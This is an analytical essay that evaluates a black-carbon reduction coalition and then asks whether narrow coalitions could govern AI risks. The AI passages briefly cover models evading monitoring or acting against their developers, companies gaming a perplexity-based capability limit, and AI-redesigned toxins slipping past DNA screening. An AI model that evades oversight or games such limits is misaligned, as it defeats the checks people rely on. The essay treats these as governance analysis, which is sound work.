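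China accounts for most of the fall in East Asia's black carbon emissions. Its emissions dropped from 3.03 million tonnes in 1995 to 1.02 million in 2019, according to *Mitigating black carbon emissions*. Almost 97% of the drop came from three changes: families switched to cleaner fuels and stoves, industry closed its crudest coke ovens, and brick makers upgraded their kilns. If China's emissions had stayed at their 1995 level, the world would have emitted roughly 7.8 million tonnes in 2019 instead of 5.8 million.

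The decline began 17 years before the coalition did and continued afterwards. *China's Contribution to Arctic Black Carbon Declined From 2009 to 2022* (Deng, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) traced it as far as the Arctic. *A Strong Anthropogenic Black Carbon Forcing Constrained by Pollution Trends over China* (2025) reports observations showing that the sunlight absorbed by the air over eastern central China has fallen by about 5.8 watts per square metre per decade.

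Stoves, coke ovens and kilns were on the 2011 assessment's list of measures, so China's experience is good evidence that the measures work. It is also evidence that a large country can carry them out without joining the coalition. The coalition attributes the global decline to better kilns, less crop burning, cleaner fuels and vehicles, and "a global push for clean air", and does not mention China.

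In Europe and North America, much of the fall came from vehicle standards that governments had been tightening since well before 2012. Emissions rose in Africa, South Asia and Latin America, so national policies elsewhere probably cut emissions by more than the net fall. The coalition may still have slowed the rise in some countries, but the regional totals cannot show this.

### What the coalition reports

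Most of the coalition's published results on black carbon date from 2016–2017. They are at very different stages:

| Result | Stage |
|---|---|
| 38 countries endorse a global strategy for low-sulphur fuel and cleaner diesel vehicles | Promise |
| Four manufacturers offer soot-free buses to 20 large cities | Promise |
| Nigeria, Togo, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana adopt low-sulphur diesel standards | Rule |
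| Mozambique, Malawi and Zimbabwe switch to low-sulphur diesel | Fuel in use |
| 255 more efficient kilns, extruders and fans in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Peru | Equipment in use |
| Jakarta buys 60 gas buses | Equipment bought |
| Rebuilt kilns in Nepal emit 60% fewer particles | Reported cut, for an unstated number of kilns |

Only the last of these is a cut in pollution, and it covers particles in general. The coalition gives no measured total for the black carbon that any of these programmes prevented.

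### Brick kilns

A kiln makes soot when coal burns without enough air. In a traditional South Asian kiln, workers often throw in a lot of coal at once, which briefly leaves the fire short of oxygen. In a zigzag kiln, workers stack the bricks so that hot air follows a winding path. Fuel and air mix better, and more of the heat goes into the bricks. The owner burns less coal and can sell more of the bricks at the top price.

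By 2017 the coalition had allocated US$3.9 million to mapping kilns, measuring their emissions, training producers and advising governments. In Colombia it trained 96 producers, and its consultations with the industry contributed to a reform of the national rules on industrial air pollution.

The 255 figure includes extruders, which only shape the clay, and fans, which only improve the air flow, so the number of new kilns could be much smaller. Some of the equipment may also be due to EELA, an energy efficiency programme for Latin American brick makers that started in 2010, according to *Modernizing Artisanal Brick Kilns*. The coalition supported some of EELA's training. By the time EELA closed, 3,975 producers had invested US$49 million in cleaner equipment, and EELA presumably deserves most of the credit.

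South Asia has converted far more kilns. *Impact of South Asian brick kiln emission mitigation strategies on select pollutants* collects the available counts:

- Bangladesh went from 150 zigzag kilns in 2009 to 4,247 in 2017.
- The Pakistani province of Punjab converted 3,203 of its 8,554 kilns.
- Parts of northern India had converted 4,089 of 25,386 by about 2017.

The government of Bangladesh began encouraging zigzag kilns in 2010, and India's pollution board asked for cleaner kilns two years before India joined the coalition. Pakistan is a more promising case for the coalition's influence. The coalition reported in 2017 that the country's kiln owners' association had started to adopt the zigzag design. If most of Punjab's conversions came later, the timing is consistent with the coalition having contributed to them. But Punjab's severe winter smog also gave its government a strong reason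 to act without the coalition.

After Nepal's 2015 earthquake, the coalition gave US$60,000 in emergency money and helped owners rebuild their kilns to a design that used 40–50% less coal. Britain then pledged £4.5 million to move 60% of the country's kilns to cleaner technology, and the coalition attributes this pledge to the success of the rebuilding. This is one of the coalition's better examples of a small grant attracting a much larger one, but a later count found that only about 10% of Nepal's kilns had changed.

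### A randomised trial in Bangladesh

Counting zigzag kilns also overstates the benefit if they are badly built or run. In Bangladesh, 81% of registered kilns are zigzag kilns, but the vast majority are built or operated incorrectly, according to *Improving Brick Manufacturing in Bangladesh to Promote Clean Air and Better Health* by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

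Brooks, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Emissions and Air Pollution From Informal Brick Kilns*, tested whether training could fix this. They randomly assigned kilns to three groups and followed them through the 2022–2023 firing season. Of the 276 kilns still operating at the end, 89 had received classroom training for owners, on-site training for workers and access to technical help all season. Another 95 had received the same, plus advice on rewarding workers for using the new methods. The remaining 92 received nothing until the trial was over.

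The two most useful changes were simple. One worker fed in coal continuously instead of in bursts, and workers stacked the bricks to let more air through. Neither required new equipment. The advice on rewards made no difference, so the researchers combined the two trained groups:

| | Untrained kilns | Effect of being offered training |
|---|---|---|
| Kilns using both practices | 19.6% | 65.2% of trained kilns did |
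| Energy per kilogram of brick | 1.07 megajoules | −10.5% |
| Coal per 100,000 bricks | 16.3 tonnes | −11.5% |
| Carbon dioxide per kiln per season | 1,903 tonnes | −171 tonnes (9%) |
| Fine particles per kiln per season | 5.02 tonnes | −0.45 tonnes (9%) |
| Spending on fuel per season | About US$209,000 | About −US$18,000 |

The 10.5% is an average over all the kilns offered training, including those that changed nothing. Training raised the share using the new practices by 45.6 percentage points. If it saved energy only at the kilns that adopted the practices because of it, those kilns saved an average of about 10.5 ÷ 0.456 = 23%. The saving of nearly a quarter in Down To Earth's *Bangladesh’s brick kilns find a shockingly simple path to going green* probably comes from this calculation.

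Training and support cost about US$486 per kiln, or less than US$3 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Using an estimate of US$185 of climate damage per tonne, the researchers valued the carbon dioxide savings at 65 times the cost, excluding health benefits. A year later, almost 74% of the trained kilns were still using the practices.

This evidence is so strong because it includes untrained kilns for comparison. At almost a fifth of them, people adopted the practices anyway, some after asking the researchers about them. A programme that counted only its own trainees would have taken credit for changes that some of them would have made without training. Kilns were chosen for training at random, so differences in fuel prices, weather or the owners' enthusiasm should average out, and the untrained group shows fairly well what would have happened without the programme. None of the coalition's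 figures on kilns has such a comparison.

The trial covered only coal-burning kilns in one part of Bangladesh and left out owners who refused to take part. The researchers seem to have calculated emissions from fuel use rather than measuring them at the chimney, and they do not report black carbon separately. They worried about helping businesses that often exploit their workers, so part of the team monitored working conditions.

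The coalition does not appear to have been involved in the trial. Boston University names as participants its own school of public health, Stanford, the health research centre icddr,b, the Indian consultancy Greentech Knowledge Solutions and the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology. J-PAL's climate initiative also supported the work. The coalition had earlier set up a group of experts on South Asian kilns, so an indirect link is possible, but there is no public evidence of one.

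The coalition could copy the method cheaply. If it can train only 100 of 200 interested kiln owners this season, it can draw lots to decide who goes first and compare the two groups before training the rest. At US$486 per kiln, the money it had allocated to bricks by 2017 would have paid for training at about 8,000 kilns, though a programme on that scale would have other costs.

### Diesel

Transport causes almost a quarter of black carbon emissions. A modern diesel engine passes its exhaust through a particulate filter, a porous ceramic block that traps soot and then burns it off, usually with a catalyst. Sulphur in the fuel damages the catalyst and forms extra particles, so the filter can clog. Governments therefore need to lower the sulphur content of diesel before they can require filters.

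Cleaner fuel alone does little to reduce soot. It mainly cuts sulphur dioxide and the sulphate particles that form from it, which is good for people's lungs but removes some of the cooling those particles provide. Soot falls when vehicles with filters replace older ones, and a lorry can easily stay on the road for twenty years.

The coalition launched its global sulphur strategy at the Paris climate conference in December 2015, and 38 countries endorsed it the following November, though the endorsements were not binding. The strategy aimed for most countries to have low-sulphur diesel by 2020, every country to be down to 50 parts per million (ppm) of sulphur by 2025, and most to reach 10 ppm by 2030. The coalition estimated that full implementation would prevent a total of 7.1 million tonnes of black carbon emissions by 2050 and about 500,000 deaths a year.

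The African fuel standards are more substantial. Several West African countries adopted them in 2016, and Nigeria agreed to import diesel with no more than 50 ppm of sulphur from 2017. The coalition had supported work on standards in 35 countries by then. The ministers' endorsement in November 2016 came too late to explain most of the West African decisions, but the coalition's earlier technical help may have mattered. By 2017 the coalition had allocated about US$5.1 million to the strategy and to emission standards, or less than US$150,000 per country. If that help brought even a few of the standards forward by a year, and fuel suppliers complied, the money probably bought good value for health.

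In Nigeria, at least, suppliers were slow to comply. In 2020 the Stakeholder Democracy Network, a group that works in the Niger Delta, published laboratory tests of fuel sold there. The official diesel contained about 2,000 ppm of sulphur, although Nigeria had agreed to a limit of 50 ppm. The EU's limit is 10 ppm. The coalition has not reported how many vehicles with filters came into use after the African standards. Indonesia adopted vehicle standards equivalent to Euro IV, but the coalition says that countries need to move quickly to the stricter Euro VI, which in practice requires filters.

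The bus programme was further from producing results. BYD, Cummins, Scania and Volvo committed to supplying soot-free technology to 20 very large cities, and the coalition lists 20 cities as "transitioning" to such buses. But companies are usually willing to sell their products, and cities still have to find the money to buy them. The coalition's US$900,030 for bus fleets comes to about US$45,000 per city, less than the price of one new bus.

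### Jakarta's gas buses

In its list of technology changes for 2016–2017, the coalition says that Jakarta bought 60 buses that run on compressed natural gas, then adds that about 1,100 gas buses operate in the city. A reader could easily conclude that the coalition helped bring about all 1,100.

The 60 buses are 5.5% of that fleet. If the total includes them, Jakarta already had about 1,040 others, so it had evidently chosen gas earlier and knew how to fuel and maintain the buses. The coalition cannot have paid for the new ones. Even at US$100,000 each, which is cheap for a city bus, they would have cost US$6 million, nearly seven times the coalition's budget for bus fleets. At most, its advice affected what the city bought or when.

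Suppose, for illustration, that each gas bus replaces a diesel bus that travels 60,000 km a year and emits 0.3 grams of black carbon per kilometre. Each replacement then saves 18 kg a year, and the 60 buses save 10.8 tonnes over ten years. The coalition's share depends on what Jakarta would have done otherwise:

| Without the coalition, Jakarta would have | The coalition's contribution |
|---|---|
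| Bought the same buses at the same time | 0 |
| Bought them a year later | 1.1 tonnes |
| Kept running diesel buses | 10.8 tonnes |

Crediting the coalition with all 1,100 buses would give a saving of 198 tonnes, about 180 times the saving from avoiding a one-year delay. But the city was already buying gas buses, so without the coalition it seems much more likely to have bought the new ones on time or slightly late than to have gone back to diesel. If the new buses replaced old gas buses, almost no soot was saved in any of these cases. The coalition could fairly claim a share of the 60 buses, probably a small one.

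The city's tender documents could settle much of this. If an early draft specified diesel buses and a later one, written after the coalition's advice, specified gas, the coalition could reasonably claim credit for most of the 60.

### Stoves

Household fuel is the largest source of black carbon. Wood and dung burn incompletely in an open fire because the fire is too cool and gets too little air. A better stove insulates the flame and improves the draught, while bottled gas and electricity remove nearly all the smoke from the kitchen. But if a household gets a gas stove and still cooks beans over wood every evening, much of the smoke remains.

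The coalition has mostly worked on rules and tests for stoves. It helped develop international standards, advised Ghana and Uganda on labels, and paid for a study of which labels Ghanaian shoppers understood. It also funded a method for calculating how much black carbon a stove project avoids, so donors could pay for results. Another project used sensors to record how often families used their clean stoves, which is much better evidence than the number of stoves handed out.

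Standards can keep buyers from wasting money on stoves that barely work, but they don't make good stoves affordable. By 2017 the coalition had allocated US$4.8 million to household energy, at a time when 2.7 billion people lacked modern stoves. Manufacturers and aid programmes distributed more than 53 million cleaner stoves and fuels in 2015. The coalition probably contributed very little to this, unless its standards improved many of the stoves, and it has published no evidence that they did.

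### Burning waste and crop residue

People burn rubbish mainly because nobody collects it, so a ban achieves little without regular collection. But if a city sends the collected food waste to an ordinary landfill, it may reduce soot while increasing methane emissions.

In Kenya, the coalition paid experts to help draft a national waste law and supported a few counties meant to serve as models. In 2017 the result was still only a draft rule and some training. Colombia adopted a national waste policy in 2016 that includes a complete ban on open burning. The coalition lists this as a partner's own action, which is fairer than its description of Jakarta.

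The coalition has used satellites to map crop residue fires and has tested alternatives to burning in India and Peru. Burning straw clears a field in an afternoon, so any alternative has to be nearly as quick and cheap. The coalition has not reported how many farmers stopped burning. Satellites could help estimate this because they can detect many fires in open fields, though they can't detect smoke from a kitchen.

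These programmes could never have cut global emissions by much, because in 2015 crop burning caused only about 5% of human-made black carbon and burning municipal waste about 1%. The programmes may matter much more to people who live next to the fires.

### Why black carbon is the hardest pollutant to judge

To compile a black carbon inventory, researchers need to know how much fuel people burn in each kind of kiln, stove or engine, and the right emission factor for each, but the data on both are often poor.

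Many of the sources are small and unregistered. When EELA asked officials in the Peruvian city of Cusco how many kilns it had, they said three to five. The programme's staff went door to door and found about 300. An inventory based on the official number would have missed at least 98% of them, and after a full count the city's emissions would have seemed to rise sharply.

The emission factors are uncertain even in rich countries, because there is no standard way to measure black carbon. *Large differences between UK black carbon emission factors* (Brighty, Staffell and ApSimon, 2025) compared two databases for fuel burning in Britain. For 64% of sources, the national inventory's black carbon value lay outside the other database's range, compared with 26% for fine particles as a group. Soot emissions also depend on how a fire burns, so the same stove can emit far more with damp wood than with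 dry.

Poorer countries often have no black carbon inventory at all. *Black carbon emissions in Jordan* (Al-Shurafat, Abdulla and colleagues, 2025) presents the first inventory for Jordan validated by local experts. It estimates emissions of 6,977 tonnes in 2022, with a range of 2,582 to 7,460. A programme that cut emissions by a fifth would save about 1,400 tonnes, far less than the width of that range. The uncertainty matters less for a trend if the same error affects every year, because the percentage change can still be right. The coalition has completed a national plan on short-lived pollutants for Jordan, yet the country's official inventories still leave out black carbon.

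The global inventories have similar problems. *Black carbon emissions generally underestimated* compares a widely used inventory with air measurements and finds it about 38% too low in high-emitting parts of the global South, where the coalition most needs to know whether its work is succeeding.

Revisions to the data can also look like progress. In 2017 the coalition said households produced 58% of black carbon in 2015. It now gives 43% for 2019. Together with its global totals, these shares imply that household emissions fell by about a third in four years. That is hard to believe, and the main reason for the apparent drop is probably that the coalition switched to a different inventory.

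Air monitoring can only partly show whether efforts to cut black carbon are working. Methane lasts long enough for a few stations to track its global level, and satellites can trace a large leak to a single site. Black carbon lasts only 4–12 days and varies from street to street, so a monitor's readings mostly reflect nearby traffic, fires and the weather. Soot in a city could fall because of cleaner buses, a wet winter or a factory closing.

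In November 2016 the coalition's ministers promised to start or improve national black carbon inventories. The inventories are worthwhile, but the coalition can test its own programmes before they are ready. The researchers in Bangladesh measured the effect of their training by recording coal use and brick output at 276 kilns, without knowing how much soot the country emits.

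## Could narrow coalitions work for particular AI risks?

Governments and companies have started forming small groups around single AI problems, such as how to test a model or when to stop making models more capable. People who write about AI governance disagree about how far such groups can replace a global institution. They mostly argue from the history of treaties on trade, weapons and the environment. The coalition does not appear to be an established model in this debate, so the comparison here is new and fairly speculative.

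### The case for small groups

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared a single global body for AI with a patchwork of smaller ones and found that each has serious drawbacks.

The main argument for small groups is speed. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of group size, because the later round also covered services and patents. But the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If negotiations on an AI treaty began today and followed that timetable, the treaty would enter into force in 2037.

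International negotiations on AI could easily be slower than most. Cihon and colleagues note that negotiations over a new technology tend to take longer when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments. Both are true of AI. The researchers think small, informal groups of like-minded members may respond faster.

A small group can also ask more of its members. Negotiators kept the Paris Agreement's legal duties weak so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. Some writers therefore want to split the rules for military AI into separate agreements on testing, liability and limits on use. A powerful state that would reject all the rules together might accept one or two of these agreements.

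Even rivals may be able to cooperate on narrow technical work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses how risky it would be for countries such as the United States and China to work together on each of four areas of safety research. The risks include speeding up a rival's dangerous capabilities and exposing secrets. The paper finds that the most suitable areas are research on how to verify claims about AI systems and research on shared protocols.

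*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of cooperation. In the model, small decentralised groups, voluntary participation and lower costs of cooperating can all help cooperation spread. The coalition's grants are roughly an attempt to lower those costs. But cooperation can also fail in small groups, and the model contains no data on real AI companies.

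There is also some historical support. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) compares fifty older mechanisms for controlling risky decisions, almost all of which began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. I think this is encouraging but weak evidence, because a rule that nobody copied is much less likely to appear on such a list.

### The fear of gaps, forum shopping and absent states

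Critics of small groups worry that each will overlook problems outside its own remit. Cihon and colleagues use HFCs as one of their main examples. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs to protect the ozone layer, which made climate change worse, and governments did not agree to correct this until 2016. A narrow AI agreement could cause a similar problem if it limited one way of making models more capable and companies switched to a riskier one.

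Having many bodies also allows *forum shopping*, where a government or company takes an issue to whichever body suits it best. When developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development body to deal with intellectual property, richer states moved the issue to another UN agency and then to what became the World Trade Organization. In AI, leading companies joined an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but seemed to give less priority to a UN forum on the internet. A state can also deliberately choose a weak forum to look active to its own public.

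Forum shopping sometimes helps, though. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process and got a treaty banning the weapons through a new one. But forum shopping mostly favours the powerful. Cihon and colleagues found that the United States had led most of the successful cases. Poorer countries and campaign groups often cannot afford to send people to every meeting.

More than a hundred institutions already deal with AI, according to a study described in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper about a body that China proposed in 2025. These institutions have no hierarchy, cluster in Europe and do not divide the work very clearly. The paper also draws on earlier research on "competitive regime creation", in which states that dislike the existing rules set up rival institutions. If a small group of Western governments formed a coalition, the states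 it left out might therefore found a rival one.

Maas, one of Cihon's co-authors, has since written a 600-page book on how to organise global AI governance. According to a review, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the book describes how the initiatives so far have fallen short, but the reviewer was struck that the book never mentions an architect.

Another objection is that governments may mean different things by the same words. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares official language in the United States, the EU and China and concludes that they "may not be governing the same thing at all". An agreement on "AI safety" could then hide a disagreement about what the term means. This seems to me a bigger problem for broad declarations than for narrow groups, which could agree on a specific test. For example, a test that counts how often a model completes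 a given hacking task gives the same number in Washington and Beijing, even if officials there worry about different consequences.

The absence of important states is the hardest objection to answer, but a global body would not necessarily solve it, because the states that lead in AI are also among those most likely to resist global rules. Cihon and colleagues accept that the underlying problem may be geopolitical, in which case a central institution would only add another layer, and they think a badly designed one could be worse than none. How much an absent state matters depends on the risk, and the coalition's experience is useful here because China was absent from it throughout.

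### What helped the coalition

The coalition worked on problems that were unusually well suited to a voluntary group. Its members could state their aims in tonnes of methane or parts per million of sulphur, and they could spread remedies that were already known. Many of the cuts also benefited the country that made them. The coalition was useful even without every country as a member, because Ghana's cuts keep methane out of the air whatever China does.

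Few AI risks meet all four conditions. There is no unit for measuring how far an AI system's aims differ from those of its developers, and no complete remedy for developers to copy. Caution mostly benefits other people, while the developer loses time and sales. An AI group would usually start from a worse position than the coalition, whose effect was modest and hard to identify.

Some AI problems come closer, such as agreeing on how to run a test. The fourth condition probably matters most in sorting them, because it determines whether willing members can achieve anything if others don't join.

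### When a few careless actors matter

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, distinguished several kinds of global problem in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). In an *aggregate-effort* problem, such as greenhouse gas emissions, the result depends on everyone's combined effort. In a *weakest-link* problem, the least careful actor determines the result. One of his examples was smallpox, which threatened every country until the last one had stopped its spread.

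If a coalition's members produce 60% of total emissions and cut their own by 20%, the total falls by 0.6 × 20% = 12%. The other 40% limits how much members can reduce the total, but it doesn't cancel their cuts as long as production doesn't move to non-members.

Suppose ten AI developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is then about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If six of them form a coalition and each cuts its own risk to 0.5%, the chance of at least one accident is still about 21%, because there is a more than 18% chance that at least one of the four developers outside the coalition causes one.

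| | Nobody acts | Six of ten act | All ten act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions, if the six produce 60% and each member cuts 20% | 100 | 88 | 80 |
| Chance of at least one accident, independent risks | 40% | 21% | 5% |
| Chance of an accident, if the least careful developer determines it | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |

The middle row is closer to an aggregate-effort problem than it may look. The expected number of accidents falls from 0.5 to 0.23. That is a 54% reduction, because 60% of the developers each cut their risk by 90%. This is an excellent result if society can recover from each accident, but if a single accident would be irreversible, the remaining 21% chance of at least one is terrible. The six members cannot get that chance below 18%, however careful they are.

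The bottom row shows a pure weakest-link problem. It applies, for example, if all ten developers use the same flawed method and the flaw either harms everyone who has not corrected it or harms nobody. The overall risk then stays at 5% until all ten have corrected the flaw. Similarly, if one developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, the care taken by the other nine does not help much.

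The coalition may also make outsiders less careful. If customers and staff leave the six careful companies for the other four, and the risk at each of those four rises from 5% to a little over 11%, the overall risk returns to 40%. Climate researchers call the equivalent problem leakage.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that each player's best reply in a weakest-link game is to match the lowest effort among the others. Members therefore have a reason to help the least careful actor improve, as richer countries did by paying for smallpox vaccination elsewhere. This works when that actor lacks money or skill, but much less well when a developer is careless on purpose to get ahead.

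### Government institutes that test AI

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is probably the group that most resembles the coalition. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it brings together the public bodies that test advanced AI. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member.

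The network took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a new focus that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes this focus as the science behind AI testing. The name no longer includes the word "safety", and the network's narrower aims may be easier to achieve.

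NAAIMES's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July 2026, about 20 months after the network began. It is mainly for independent organisations that test models, and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance.

Comparability matters because different testing rules can produce opposite results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see the model fail, but a tester who allows ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Two governments with different rules may therefore disagree about whether the same model is dangerous.

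Members also publish on unsettled questions. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or let a developer train a model on the test. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole product, not only the model inside it. France's institute advises testers who are short of time to ask which results would change a decision. At its 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network chose to examine AI agents next, which carry out tasks on their own.

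Most of the benefit goes to participating members. A small institute gets methods it could not have developed alone, and companies may face one set of tests instead of ten. Some of this work probably fits another of Barrett's categories, *single best effort*, where one good solution is enough for everyone. A published test is still useful if China does not take part, and Chinese researchers can use it too.

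But a government or company outside the network can release an untested model or ignore a bad result. The network measures models but does not set limits for them. In the terms used for the coalition, its guidance is an output, and its influence would count as an outcome if a company delayed a release or a regulator wrote the method into a rule.

This is a realistic hope, since the coalition's company reporting standard for methane followed much the same route into EU law. Six AI companies also created an opening in September 2026, when they signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI at the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord includes external audits, and the auditors will need a method. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the accord binding.

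It will be hard to tell what the network itself achieved, as it is with the coalition. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote in February 2026 that the network's early consensus reflected much of the work NIST's AI centre was already doing. It also promised that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. If an American method spreads around the world, the cause may be the network, or simply that the largest AI companies are American.

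### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. The worry is that an AI system could help someone with limited training plan how to build a dangerous virus, and that a supplier would then send them the DNA they need. Screening an order means comparing it with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

In 2009 several suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to organise screening themselves. Its members, which include companies from the United States, Europe and China, agree to screen both orders and customers. The consortium has said that they account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. In 2024 the US government published rules that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to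 revise or replace the rules.

The risk that AI helps someone obtain dangerous DNA suits a narrow coalition better than most AI risks do. Suppliers can already screen orders, and some of the screening software is free. Outsiders can also measure whether screening works by sending suppliers disguised test orders. Researchers at MIT did this with fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them. The members' share of the market, like a share of emissions, is a poor guide to what they do.

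AI is also making the lists harder to keep up to date. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. Suppliers all benefit from a group in which they share such updates quickly.

The weak point is the supplier outside the group. Suppose there are ten suppliers, eight of which screen and stop 95% of dangerous orders:

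| Buyer | Chance of getting the DNA |
|---|---|
| Tries one supplier at random | 24% |
| Tries up to three at random, with no consequences after a refusal | 60% |
| Knows which two do not screen | 100% |

Screening therefore works quite well against a careless buyer but hardly at all against a well-informed one. If the first refusal led to a report and the police stopped the buyer from trying again, the 60% in the second row would fall back to 24%. Sharing information about refusals may therefore help more than recruiting another member. Neither helps against the buyer in the last row, or against someone who owns a benchtop DNA-making machine whose manufacturer hasn't built in screening.

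The figures show the chance of getting the DNA, not of causing an outbreak. The buyer would still need equipment, skill and probably several attempts, so screening is one of several barriers.

The incentives are also worse than for methane leaks. A supplier that screens has to pay staff to investigate false alarms and will lose some customers to faster or cheaper competitors. Screening gives its reputation some protection, but mainly benefits the public. In the earlier example of the eleven countries, this is closer to a home benefit of 4 than of 12. The last few suppliers probably won't screen voluntarily, so reaching them will probably take laws or rules for buyers.

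Still, DNA screening has one advantage over agreements between AI developers, which is that it works the same way whichever AI model the buyer used, even if that model's developer ignores every safety agreement. Screening depends instead on a smaller set of companies that ship a physical product. Governments can regulate those companies more easily, as they did the factories that make HFCs.

### Limits on capability, measured by perplexity

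On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a much more ambitious proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human ability. AI companies would agree on a series of limits, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

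The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from huge amounts of text to give a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If it gives the correct one a probability of *p* each time, its perplexity is 1/*p*. A probability of 25% gives a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words, and 50% gives a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity therefore means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

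Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure about a week earlier and published the company's own figures. He said that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were too urgent to wait (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Loss is useful because it is a single number that has kept its meaning while many tests of AI have become too easy (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

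No one has yet joined a coalition to limit AI capabilities. OpenAI has proposed limits but does not say where the first should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The six companies in the White House accord (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) would be a natural starting group, though none of them is Chinese. The accord is not a strong precedent for limits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

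### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures. He also wants to prevent AI from building ever more capable AI without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

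A limit on loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

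OpenAI's history suggests that such a limit might miss much of the progress in AI. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, nearly all the progress in between came from training done after pretraining. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now than in 2024.

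Kaplan also thinks a company could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. An inspector would spot this trick, but probably not every subtler one. Even honest companies divide text into units in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

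The remaining drawback most resembles the story of HFCs. If companies are barred from improving pretraining, they have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Limiting pretraining, the safer stage, could therefore increase the overall risk.

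Kaplan would track loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These four measures cover more of the problem than loss alone, but they are harder to turn into one limit because a model could pass on three and fail on the fourth. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures on AI's share of the company's research, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it uses its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems.

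### How much a partial agreement could achieve

Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would help, even as proposed, if a reasonable outside body judged compliance. They think such a body could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts for comparing companies. They worry more about what they call an overhang, in which companies keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. Capabilities could then jump if someone stole those methods or a company left the agreement.

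A developer outside the coalition can undo much of the benefit even without stealing anything. Suppose the members are eight months ahead of the best outsider, and both would otherwise advance at the same speed. If the members stop at a limit, the outsider reaches it eight months later and can carry on, so the agreement delays development beyond the limit by at most eight months. If leaked methods let the outsider advance twice as fast, the delay falls to at most four months. The delay could be valuable if members used it to improve their safeguards, but it would not permanently reduce the risk.

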